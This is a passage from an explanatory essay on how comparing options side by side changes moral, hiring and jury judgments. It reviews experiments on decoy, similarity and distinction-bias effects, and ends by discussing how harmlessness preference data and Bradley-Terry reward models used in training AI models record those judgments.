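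Comparison can make a stereotype stronger when people compare groups instead of individuals. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025), evaluators judged whether a candidate had passed a set mark on a maths and science test. They knew the candidate's sex and the pass rates for men and women in the pool. Once evaluators know that 60% of the men passed, the women's pass rate is irrelevant to a man's chances. But evaluators were 6 percentage points more likely to classify a candidate from a group with a 60% pass rate as passing when the other sex's rate was 40% instead of 60%. Similarly, they were 6 points less likely to classify a candidate from a group with a 40% pass rate as passing when the other sex had the higher rate.

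The effect helped women when they were the stronger group, and Coffman and colleagues found no bias against either sex on average across all the pools. Although the irrelevant contrast between groups did harm, information about the individual candidate helped. Evaluators in these comparisons could buy up to five imperfect clues about the candidate's own performance for five cents each, but in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. Evaluators who had this choice misclassified 25% of candidates, while others who had to look at all five clues misclassified 16%.

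### Hiring five people instead of one

A company can also change how many posts each manager fills. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) ran six preregistered experiments with 3,509 people. Some chose one person, and others chose a set of three or five. Everyone could compare the candidates for each post, so both conditions used joint evaluation. The table shows how often people chose women, with brackets where the difference was not statistically significant.

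| What people were choosing | Chose one | Chose a set |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for a technology company | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology staff, with a question about diversity afterwards | (15.3%) | (21.1%) |
| Technology staff, with no mention of diversity | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Technology staff, after reading that the company values diversity | (36.5%) | (37.1%) |
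| A leader for a real business competition team | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers for a real conference | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Chang and colleagues argue that people notice diversity when they are putting together a group, whereas a single person cannot be diverse. This fits the results for the technology company, where the number of posts people filled made no difference once they had read that the company valued diversity. In another experiment, where most of the candidates were women, people who filled one post at a time chose fewer men.

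The number of women went up here because people paid more attention to sex, whereas Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison helps by making people pay less attention to it. *Let's choose one of each* by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) similarly encouraged diversity by dividing candidates into groups by sex or nationality so that people would pick from each. Neither approach necessarily makes hiring more accurate. In the technology experiments by Chang and colleagues, the woman always had a moderate amount of experience, so choosing her could mean passing over a more experienced man.

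### Promotion votes at six universities

The largest field test concerns race. In *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,804 promotion decisions at six American universities. They counted an evaluation as joint if a department had more than one candidate for the same rank in the same year. By this definition, 906 candidates were evaluated jointly and 898 separately.

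Without controls, the share of negative votes in the department was about 10 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic candidates than for White and Asian candidates in separate evaluation, and the gap was close to zero in joint evaluation. After controlling for publications, grants, discipline and department size, the share of negative votes was about 9 points lower in joint than in separate evaluation for Black and Hispanic candidates, and about 3 points higher for White and Asian candidates. Part of the gap therefore closed because committees voted against White and Asian candidates more often.

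Joint evaluation did not significantly change the racial gap in unanimous votes (p = .17), and it had no significant direct effect on the gap in the provost's final decision (p = .46). Masters-Waage and colleagues do estimate that it made promotion 16.2% more likely for Black and Hispanic candidates, but they calculated this figure from how department votes feed into the provost's decision. Joint evaluation also had no significant effect on the gap between men and women (p = .28). Men and women received similar votes to begin with, so there was no gender gap to reduce, and the result is little evidence of whether Bohnet's finding holds outside the laboratory.

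The candidates were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although both groups had similar records and had spent the same time in their previous rank. Only about 12% of the candidates were Black or Hispanic. Inside Higher Ed reported that an earlier study of nearly 1,600 faculty members by the same team found a racial disparity in college-wide committees but not in department votes. The later result depends on a gap in department votes, which the earlier study did not find.

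It is also unclear how much the committees compared candidates. They voted on each candidate individually, possibly in different meetings up to about a month apart. Masters-Waage and colleagues had considered the opposite prediction, that a White colleague's candidacy would make a Hispanic candidate's ethnicity more noticeable and lead to worse treatment. Of 285 professors who had served on promotion committees, 43% expected separate evaluation to be better for minority candidates and 17% expected joint evaluation to be better.

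The votes contradicted the pessimists, but they can't show that committees became more accurate. The researchers had no measure of how good a professor each candidate became, and neither publications nor grants significantly predicted the votes. The smaller racial gap could mean that committees read each record more carefully, or that they wanted to treat colleagues considered in the same year similarly.

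## How the choice of comparison can mislead

In Bohnet's experiment, employers always compared someone who had scored 10 with someone who had scored 9. A recruiter who wanted them to hire the person with 9 could have shown that person beside someone who had scored 6. Joint evaluation therefore covers more than one condition, because people's judgment of one option can change with the other options they see beside it. This change is called a *choice-set effect*.

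### A bad option that helps its neighbour

Suppose a hurricane has hit a small town, and an official has to pick a rescue plan. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and Plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. The plans are nearly equal, since on average A saves 10 people and B saves 9.9. Now add Plan D, with a 40% chance of saving 22 people. Nobody has a reason to pick D, because A has the same odds and saves three more. If adding D raises the share of people who choose A, that is an *attraction effect*, and D is a *decoy*. A decoy with a 25% chance of saving 33 people would draw people to Plan B instead.

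In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) gave 51 students pairs of problems like this one. Plans A and B stayed the same within each pair, but the decoy was worse than A in one problem and worse than B in the other. Every problem had three options, so a change in the number of options can't explain the results. However, the experiment measures the effect of switching decoys, not the effect of adding a third plan to the first two.

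Most students chose the same plan both times. Most of those who switched chose A beside A's decoy and B beside B's. If they had switched through carelessness, the opposite pattern should have been just as common.

Two larger experiments, with Americans recruited online, added dilemmas that people can't settle by multiplying numbers. For example, participants had to choose which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, given each one's motive and risk of reoffending. They also had to choose between cheap laptops and laptops from companies that treat their workers well. The table shows the share of switches that followed the decoy, where 50% would mean no effect. (The figures for the larger experiments are approximate.)

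| Experiment | People | Decoy worse in one respect | Decoy worse in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plans | 51 | 84% | 76% |
| Seven dilemmas, with the two versions a day apart | 475 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven dilemmas, with both versions in one session | 456 | 67% | 69% |

The effect was small in the larger experiments. In the last one, people followed the decoy in about 10% of pairs and went against it in about 5%, so decoys changed the outcome in roughly one pair in 20. In the experiment that ran over several days, the effect appeared when people first saw the dilemmas but not when they saw them again, possibly because they remembered their answers.

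The decoy's effect also varied between dilemmas. In one, people chose between boots that differed in price and in how the maker treated its workers. In the first of the larger experiments, only about a quarter of switches in this dilemma were toward the option the decoy was meant to favor. After Hao and Lewis widened the price differences, more than 80% were. They suggest that the original prices were too close for people to care about the difference. That could explain why the decoy had no effect, but not why most switches went the other way.

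Another explanation is that people disagree about which option is the bad one. In one dilemma, the intended decoy was a prisoner who had robbed a child to help a sick parent, and it was meant to favour a prisoner who had robbed a child to help a sick child. Someone who thinks a sick parent is the better excuse would see the decoy as the better option. Hao and Lewis had asked 57 students to rank such motives and other features, and kept the features on which more than half agreed. They then simulated 500 people with rankings drawn from those students. The simulation predicted fairly well which dilemmas would produce more switches towards the favoured option, so differences in people's rankings probably explain part of the variation between dilemmas.

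Hao and Lewis don't think following a decoy is necessarily irrational. Someone who can't work out whether A or B is better can still see that A beats D, and may take this as a small reason to favor A. When the options were bets, people who more often followed decoys chose bets with slightly higher expected winnings, though Hao and Lewis found no such advantage for the rescue plans. But A's win over D is poor evidence that A is better than B if someone included D to make A look good.

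### A similar option that does harm

An option can also lower approval of a similar option shown alongside it. In *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) told 168 students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people and asked them to rate their approval of each available action from −3 to 3. Pushing a man off a bridge would kill only him, while flipping a switch would kill either two or four people, depending on the student's group.

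| Options | People | Push (1 dies) | Flip the switch | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | −0.70 | | 0.19 |
| Switch that kills two, or do nothing | 42 | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch that kills four, or do nothing | 19 | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch that kills two, or do nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch that kills four, or do nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

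When students had three options, they rated pushing lower if the switch would kill two people, close to the one death from pushing. They rated doing nothing lower if the switch would kill four, close to the five deaths from doing nothing. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .02). Shallow and colleagues call this a *similarity effect*. In a shop, a new product often takes most of its buyers from the product it resembles. This kind of competition can't fully explain the students' ratings, because they rated every option and could have approved of them all.

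The lower rating for pushing may reflect a sensible moral view. Pushing the man saves only one more life than a switch that kills two, which is a weak reason for such a violent act, but it saves three more than a switch that kills four. The ratings for doing nothing are harder to defend. Doing nothing seems worse when the switch would save three lives overall than when it would save one. Students with two options agreed, rating inaction −0.40 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. When pushing was added as a third option, the order reversed, with ratings of 0.23 and −0.86. This reversal is better evidence than the ratings for pushing that the choice of options distorted people's judgment, though the −0.86 comes from only 21 students.

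Plan D helped Plan A because D was plainly worse. Flipping a switch that kills two people isn't plainly worse than pushing one person to their death, since it kills one more person but is less violent. So whether an option helps or harms a similar one may depend on whether people see it as plainly worse, and they may disagree about that, as the prisoners show.

### Differences that only a comparison reveals

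A comparison between just two options can still make a small difference look large. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Some students saw four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. Others saw one figure, imagined it was their actual result, and rated their happiness.

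| Copies sold | Happiness, comparing all four | Happiness, seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points of happiness. Among students who saw only one figure, the gap was 0.7 points. This overestimate is an example of distinction bias.

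Hsee and Zhang expect the bias when options differ in degree, but not when one is good and the other bad. Selling no copies is clearly a failure, and students who compared the sales figures didn't overestimate the gap between selling 0 and 80 copies. Hsee and Zhang also don't expect the bias when people can easily judge a value on its own. When the students imagined a professor's grade for the book instead of its sales, the comparison made almost no difference.

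Replications have had mixed results. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poetry result, but not a result about handling lists of pleasant or unpleasant words.

The bias can lead people to choose badly for others. In another experiment by Hsee and Zhang, 55 Chinese students chose a task for people who would never learn of the alternative. Those people would either write about a failure in their lives while eating a large chocolate, or write about a success while eating a small one. About 65% chose the failure and the large chocolate. Yet people who wrote about a success and ate the small chocolate were much happier than those who did the other task, averaging 2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4.

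A moral equivalent might be a hospital manager deciding how to tell patients about a medical error. A cold letter can go out in six weeks, and a kind one in eight. When the manager compares them side by side, the two-week difference is obvious and may lead the manager to choose the cold letter. A patient who receives only one letter may barely notice the extra two weeks, but will notice if the letter is cold. Raters who compare two AI responses are in a similar position to the manager, because a user will usually read only one.

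But a difference can matter morally even if nobody who sees only one option would notice it. If one policy injures 80 people and another injures 160, observers who each hear about only one policy may be about equally upset. The additional 80 injuries are still a reason to reject the second policy. Distinction bias is a moral error only when what matters is how someone will experience the option they get.

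### Choosing what the jury sees

If courts let lawyers choose the comparison cases, lawyers could exploit the effect those cases have on jurors' judgments. Sunstein and colleagues considered showing jurors cases of other kinds, so that they wouldn't judge an injury only against other injuries. They rejected the idea because jurors can't study every kind of case and any small selection would be arbitrary. They also warned that it would be easy to pick a category that raised or lowered jurors' outrage and their awards.

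Their own experiment gives stronger evidence that comparison can raise awards than that it can lower them. Comparison raised awards for injuries but didn't significantly change those for financial harm. An injured person's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear about a fraud, but a company accused of fraud might gain little if the jury heard about an injury.

The direction of a comparison's effect can also be hard to predict. Sunstein and colleagues raise the same worry about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. They cite research in which people offered more for later programmes if the first one they saw was highly valued. The first programme seems to have anchored later offers upward rather than making later programmes look trivial by contrast. Similarly, showing a jury a grave injury could make a fraud seem minor, or it could get the jurors used to large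 sums.

### One score for every partner

Choice-set effects are a problem for reward models, which usually give each response a single score. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, known as the Bradley-Terry model. It chooses the scores that best fit raters' choices on the assumption that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and r_A and r_B are their scores. Under this formula, a response can beat one alternative and lose to another only if the alternatives have different scores. If A has a higher score than B, it must also do better than B against every other response.

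Raters need not behave this way. Take the earlier request for a letter to the elderly aunt, and call the lie response A and the mild letter response B. Now add response C, which refuses honestly but insults the user. Each comparison might draw attention to a different fault:

| Pair | Fault that stands out | Rated less harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B puts pressure on the aunt | A, by 60% of raters |
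| B and C | C insults the user | B, by 60% |
| C and A | A lies | C, by 60% |

No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives all three the same score, as if raters had no preference in any pair. The choice of pairs also affects which response scores highest. If the developers collect labels only for A against B and B against C, A scores highest, and the fitted scores imply that it would beat C 69% of the time, when it would win only 40%.

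A more flexible model could represent the cycle. *DeepHalo* (2026) splits an option's value into a part that belongs to the option itself and parts that depend on the other options present. In the example, the three responses would have equal values of their own, and each would gain about 0.4 when paired with the response it beats. But a developer who wants to score a new response on its own would still have to decide which comparison should count.

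*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models raters who may attend closely to what matters in one pair and ignore it in another. If they ignore it completely, their label carries no information about which response they would prefer after careful thought, though it looks like any other label in the data.

The experiments on rescue plans and trolleys don't show how often any of this happens with AI responses. Their clearest effects involved a third option, and a rater who sees only two responses has no third one as a decoy. The risk is more direct when raters rank several responses at once. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a suitable test, with language models as judges, that counts the cases in which a judge prefers A to B when C is the third response, but prefers B to A when D replaces C. Developers could run the same test on human raters. For labels collected in pairs, they could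 fit scores to some of the pairs and check whether those scores predict raters' choices when the same responses are paired with different ones.

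## Which mode gives the better moral judgment

A badly chosen comparison can distort a judgment, but so can the lack of any comparison. Sunstein argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general. He calls it "far too simple" to conclude, as people often do, that joint evaluation must be better because it provides more information. Choosing between the two modes requires a standard, and there are at least four: whether a judgment is accurate, whether it is consistent with the person's other judgments, whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and whether it suits its purpose.

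Of the two factory managers, Moss spilled 40 kilograms of solvent and reported it, while Reed spilled 10 and lied. Moss looked worse in joint evaluation, and Reed looked worse in separate evaluation. If real people judged them this way, which ranking should we trust?

### Where someone can check the answer

Joint evaluation often works well when there is a right answer. Employers who compared candidates were less likely to hire the weaker one, which is why Bohnet and colleagues call joint evaluation the money-maximising procedure. Sunstein takes another example from the economist John List. One package holds ten valuable baseball cards, and another holds ten valuable cards and three of little value. People tend to value the smaller package more when they see only one, and the larger package more when they see both. If the ten valuable cards are the same in both packages, the separate ranking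 is a mistake, because the owner of the larger package could throw the other three away.

Some moral cases have the same structure. Suppose one charity cleans ten polluted beaches well, and another cleans ten just as well and does a poor but harmless job on three more. Someone who reads only about the second charity may dwell on the three poor jobs. Someone who compares the two can see that the second has done at least as much good, and people can agree on that without sharing a moral theory.

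Moss and Reed are harder to judge because each did worse than the other in one respect. Joint evaluation helps people see that Moss's spill was four times as large, but it doesn't help them weigh the extra solvent against a lie. Two people could know exactly what each spill did to the river, agree that inspectors depend on honest managers, and still rank Moss and Reed differently.

People may not even need a second manager for comparison to judge the facts more accurately. A table of past spills would show them whether 40 kilograms is a lot, just as knowing the usual range of distortion helped Hsee's students judge a CD player. The success of joint evaluation in hiring is therefore a good reason to give people more information about the harm, but it offers little support for trusting how they then weigh that harm against the lie.

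### Treating like cases alike

Researchers can test whether people treat equivalent cases alike even when nobody can check which answer is correct. In *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference study, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Using a six-point scale, they first judged the cases separately and then had a chance to reconsider.

The researchers added up the gaps between each person's answers:

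Inconsistency score = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₅ − b₅|

Here a and b are the answers to the two cases in a pair. Someone who answers 5 to one case and 2 to its equivalent adds 3 points to the total, which can range from 0 to 25.

In the second round, the researchers assigned people to three groups. One judged the cases separately again, and another saw both cases in a pair on one screen. The third also saw both, but first looked at their earlier answers and said whether those were consistent.

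| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Average fall per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate again | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Joint | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Joint, after a prompt about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Joint evaluation reduced inconsistency significantly more than repeated separate evaluation (p < .001), but the effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the prompt reduced inconsistency further, but not significantly (p = .069), and it did not increase the share of inconsistencies that people fully resolved.

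In the first round, people gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs, and those answers differed by about 1.7 points on average. Across the three groups, 54% of these inconsistencies remained at least in part, including some that people had openly recognised. Recognising an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some people reduced inconsistencies they had not recognised.

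The study is good evidence that comparison makes people more consistent. It is weaker evidence that comparison makes them right more often, because the inconsistency score falls whichever answer a person changes to match the other. If 5 was the right answer to both cases, someone who first said 5 and 2 can remove the inconsistency by saying 2 and 2, which leaves two wrong answers instead of one. People who see two similar stories on one screen may also match their answers because they guess that the researchers want them to.

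The measure also depends on the researchers being right that the cases are equivalent. Moss and Reed clearly aren't, so a person can blame them differently without being inconsistent. But it is inconsistent to rank Reed as worse in one mode and Moss as worse in the other. To be consistent, the person must give up one of these rankings, but consistency alone is no reason to give up the one from separate evaluation.

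Comparison can also make different people consistent in opposite ways. In the trolley experiments by Barak-Corren and colleagues, comparing cases moved people towards either saving the most lives or refusing to act at all, and the researchers warn that it may polarise moral judgment. One person might decide that only the amount of solvent matters, and another that only honesty does. Either person would be more consistent than someone who cares about both and can't say how much, but neither would obviously be wiser.

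A second person may expose an inconsistency better than a second case does. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, 2025) ran two preregistered experiments with samples representative of the British population (814 and 1,623 people). They found that people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. A colleague could point out that a regulator has ranked Moss and Reed both ways, and ask why.

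Sometimes the regulator can justify being inconsistent. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue the same about language models, holding that each of six kinds of moral consistency has justified exceptions. They want models to treat consistency as a norm that other reasons can override, as long as those reasons are recognisable and the model makes them clear. A regulator could meet the same condition by blaming Reed more at a hearing about false reports and Moss more at a hearing about damage to the river, but not by explaining the difference only as a result of seeing them on different days.

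### When a sense of proportion goes too far

In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, written soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Mark Kelman (2002) doubted that a wider comparison makes a judgment better. He observed that people who would normally be angry about a dishonest garage, or upset that their child had cheated at school, now felt that such things were trivial compared with the attacks. They were comparing a wider range of events, but Kelman called this a temporary madness, not a more rational outlook. Someone who responds to every misfortune with "It's not cancer" has dulled emotions, which may make it harder to respond sensibly.

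Replying to the study of punitive damages by Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, Kelman denied that people make the same kind of error as in a visual illusion when a wrong seems worse to them beside minor wrongs than beside grave ones. He compared the study's view of moral judgment to the illusion in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than an identical one does among large circles. Anyone who thinks those two circles differ in size is mistaken, and a ruler will show it.

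People who read about Reed beside a manager whose negligence caused a fatal explosion may come to feel that Reed's lie hardly matters, since nobody died. But they have learned nothing new about the lie or the river, and Reed's employer still has good reason to be angry. Reading about Reed would probably do little to change anyone's view of the explosion. Kelman argues that even if judgments made within a category are less stable in this way, that doesn't make them irrational. Stable judgments aren't necessarily better, since a person who no longer cares about anything short of a disaster may have very stable ones.

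The objection is strongest when comparison is used to decide how much blame someone deserves, and weaker when it is used to rank cases. People can agree that the explosion was worse than the lie and still punish the lie severely. The Texan experiment also gives little support to the fear that comparison dulls moral reactions, since comparing cases raised some awards and did not significantly lower the others. However, the injuries in that study were far less terrible than a terrorist attack.

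In their reply, Sunstein and colleagues said they had never considered judgments within a category irrational, or a wide comparison always best. They agreed that consistency is one value among several, writing that "coherence is not a trumping value". An inconsistent system may be better than one that is consistent but unjust throughout. For example, an agency that fined every polluter one dollar per kilogram and ignored lies would apply the same rule to Moss and Reed but punish both far too lightly.

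The remaining disagreement is mostly about which inconsistencies are worth correcting. Sunstein and colleagues wanted to correct at least the most obvious anomalies, for example by having courts raise unusually low awards and reduce unusually high ones. They thought people could do this without agreeing on what full consistency would require.

Kelman also distinguished inconsistency within one person from the translation problem, in which equally outraged juries award very different sums even though no juror has contradicted themselves. Showing each juror more cases could make that juror more consistent while leaving the juries' awards just as far apart.

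### Emotion and second thoughts

Another standard is whether people would still endorse a judgment after thinking it over. People sometimes regret judgments they made in anger, for example. The main moral argument for joint evaluation appeals to something like this standard. In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011) argue that moral problems often provoke emotions, which lead to intuitive judgments of right and wrong. They say these emotions can be informative but can also cause ethical failures that a more analytical approach would avoid, and they propose comparing options as a way to manage them. Bazerman's talk abstract *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions* (2015) adds that comparison can help people make decisions that fit their long-term preferences.

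On this account, someone who reads only about Reed gets angry about the lie, and that anger largely determines how much they blame Reed. Someone who reads about both Reed and Moss also has to think about the solvent.

The evidence for the argument needs some care because Francesca Gino co-wrote the 2011 review. Harvard University requested the retraction of four of Gino's articles in 2023 over concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators document the data behind their joint papers. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Another article, *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless* (2010), by Gino, Shu and Bazerman, concerns seemingly irrelevant influences on judgments of unethical behaviour. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on its Many Co-Authors page that a direct replication had not confirmed the result of a representative study,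 and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

That article should therefore not count as evidence for joint evaluation. Gino did not co-author the experiments on drug prices, hiring or trolley dilemmas, so they provide independent evidence that comparison changes judgments. But none of them shows that comparison does this by restraining emotion.

Kaplan (2014) objected that the argument sets up a false choice between an emotional self and a reasoning self. People are aware of feeling and thinking at the same time, and both play a part whether they compare options or consider one alone. This seems right about the managers. A person who learns that Moss spilled four times as much may feel angrier at Moss, and a person who sees only Reed may reason that inspections can't work if managers lie. The philosopher James Woodward (2014) similarly calls the contrast in his title, *Emotion Versus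 Cognition in Moral Decision-Making*, "a dubious dichotomy", drawing on neurobiology and on the role that learning from rewards plays in emotion.

In *Reply*, Shu, Bazerman and colleagues (2013) accepted that emotion and reasoning occur together in both modes, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They claimed only that people are *more likely* to base moral judgments on emotion when they consider one option at a time. The reply has the earlier date, although it answers Kaplan.

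Kaplan's objection doesn't refute this version, and some evidence supports it. In four online experiments, people rated the priority of public policies and reported how they felt about the problems behind them. Stronger feelings went with higher priority in both modes, but the link was stronger when people saw one policy at a time. Feelings were about as strong in either mode, so comparison apparently didn't calm people down. Instead, it made the policies easier to evaluate, which gave people's views about importance more influence on the priorities they set.

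If the same happens with Moss and Reed, people will be as angry about the lie in joint evaluation as in separate evaluation, but will give the spill more weight. That would be a better defence of comparison than the claim that it suppresses emotion, because people would be taking account of something they had neglected. It still wouldn't show that they end up with the right balance. Anger at a lie can be a response to a real reason for blame, and people who judge with less anger may also take less notice of the dishonesty.

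It is uncertain whether people would endorse the joint ranking on reflection. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that most people, in most conditions, prefer to see a case in a broad context and have more confidence in judgments made that way, at least in principle. They call this suggestion very tentative. The 2026 consistency study only partly fits it, because people often changed their answers when they saw equivalent cases together but also left many inconsistencies in place.

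Using reflection as the standard has a deeper problem. To ask someone which of their two rankings they endorse, a researcher has to show them both managers, which is itself joint evaluation. Whatever makes Moss look worse in a comparison could then influence their reflection too. Philosophers who favour *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of cases until they fit together, face the same problem if they start by comparing cases side by side.

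We could reduce this bias by asking people which procedure they want before they know the cases. They could imagine that they might be either manager, or someone living by either river, and say whether the regulator should see one file or two. Their answer wouldn't depend on a contrast between 40 kilograms and 10. But people might still disagree, and we would have no further way to decide between them by reflection.

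### What the judgment is for

Sunstein proposes that the right mode depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring harm. Neither mode suits every goal, because joint evaluation is prone to distinction bias and misleading contrasts, and in separate evaluation people neglect whatever is hard to judge alone.

Moss and Reed would face different judges with different purposes:

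| Who is judging | What they need to know | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator deciding which manager to prosecute first | Which case is more serious overall | Joint evaluation |
| Reed's employer, deciding whether Reed can keep safety records | Whether Reed is honest | Separate evaluation, since Moss's spill is irrelevant |
| A company predicting how the town beside Moss's river will react | How people feel when they know of only one spill | Separate evaluation |
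| A legislator setting fines to deter spills | The harm, and the chance that inspectors discover it | A calculation |

The legislator's problem shows why the purpose of a judgment can matter more than the mode. A standard argument in law and economics is that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of being caught, so that polluters expect to pay for the damage they do. Suppose each kilogram of solvent causes $1,000 of damage. Moss reported the 40-kilogram spill, so the probability is 1 and the fine is $40,000. Reed lied about a 10-kilogram spill. If inspectors discover one in five spills that managers lie about, Reed's fine is $10,000 / 0.2 = $50,000. If they discover half, it is $20,000.

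Reed should therefore pay more than Moss only if inspectors discover fewer than a quarter of such spills. People who feel outraged by the lie might reach the same ranking, but they could not learn the discovery rate from either mode of evaluation. This supports what Sunstein and colleagues say in their reply to Kelman, that it makes little sense to rely on juries if the goal is optimal deterrence.

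Matching the evaluation mode to the situation has limits too. A verdict reached without comparison isn't necessarily the fairest just because juries usually see one case. The rules that keep other cases out of court may be the problem. Similarly, the company that correctly predicts the town's reaction has not learned whether the town is right. Choosing a mode requires first deciding what the judgment should achieve, so people who disagree about whether punishment should deter or express outrage will also disagree about which mode is better.

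Both modes also let interested parties influence the result. Moss's lawyer would want Moss judged alone, while Reed's lawyer would want the two cases judged together. Sunstein thinks global evaluation, which considers a much wider range of cases, would be much better in the right circumstances but is often not feasible. A regulator with good records of past spills and false reports could come closer to it than a jury could, and neither lawyer could choose the comparison.

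Where that isn't possible, the regulator could judge each manager alone, then judge both together, and write down the reason for any change. If Moss seems worse because the regulator has realised how large the spill was, that is a reason to keep the new ranking. If the lie merely seems petty beside a large number, the regulator should reconsider why the lie was wrong.

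## What a harmlessness comparison can and cannot record

A regulator who ranks Moss and Reed can write down the reasons, but a rater who compares two responses from an AI model usually records much less, often only which one is more harmful. What a reward model can learn about harm depends on the question the rater answers and the answers the form allows.

### From intuition to written rules

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected an early and widely used set of harmlessness comparisons. Workers recruited online chatted with a language model and tried to provoke it into doing harm, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that response, so it tended to become more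 harmful. The main dataset contains about 42,000 of these comparisons.

Anthropic largely let the workers decide what counted as harmful, hoping that a variety of views would make up for the lack of close checking. Its researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about harm. They agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

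Workers could also show how strongly they preferred one response. Bai and colleagues used this information only to drop the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally. The dataset therefore has no ties and no label for "both harmful". A worker who slightly preferred one of two insults could produce the same label as a worker who saw a dangerous answer beside a safe one. Dropping the weakest preferences probably removed some choices by workers who were indifferent, the same problem that arose in the forced choices about whom to help. But it also removed the information that the two responses were about equally bad.

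A harmlessness comparison doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines preference datasets using written principles, such as avoiding harm, valuing human equality and respecting human rights. If two principles favour different responses, the label doesn't show which one the rater followed. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an AI model uses such principles to make the harmlessness comparisons.

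Later datasets often combine comparisons with judgments of single responses. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues had people and AI models work together to label each response as safe or unsafe, sort the unsafe ones into 19 kinds of harm, and assign one of three levels of severity:

- Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for help from the government or professionals.
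- Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair.

Raters then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness comparison has a winner even when both responses are harmful, but the separate labels show that neither is acceptable. A developer can use those labels to decide which comparison to follow. One method in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) picks the more helpful response if both are harmless, and otherwise the less harmful one.

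Separate ratings are also useful when the comparison isn't specifically about harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose the better of two medical answers and rated each one's harmlessness from −2 to +2. In 46% of the comparisons, they rated the answer they chose as no safer than the other. Someone who saw only the choices could easily assume that the clinicians had judged the chosen answer safer, when they may have preferred it for being clearer or more complete.

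In some recent datasets, an AI model does much of the comparing. For *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset of 53,101 requests with images, a large model made the first comparisons for harmlessness and helpfulness. The developers used these labels to train a reward model for each quality, and both then scored all the candidate responses.

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 scores responses one at a time. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

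reward = h × s

A response that fully complies with the safety policy gets an *s* of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a value in between. A response with an *s* of 0 gets no credit, even if it is very helpful. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written specification of what is safe.

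### A constant for every prompt

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores, looks like this with the prompt included:

P(y₁ beats y₂ on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, and a higher score r means a less harmful response.

Now add a number c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The number can be different for another prompt. The difference between the two scores becomes:

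(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

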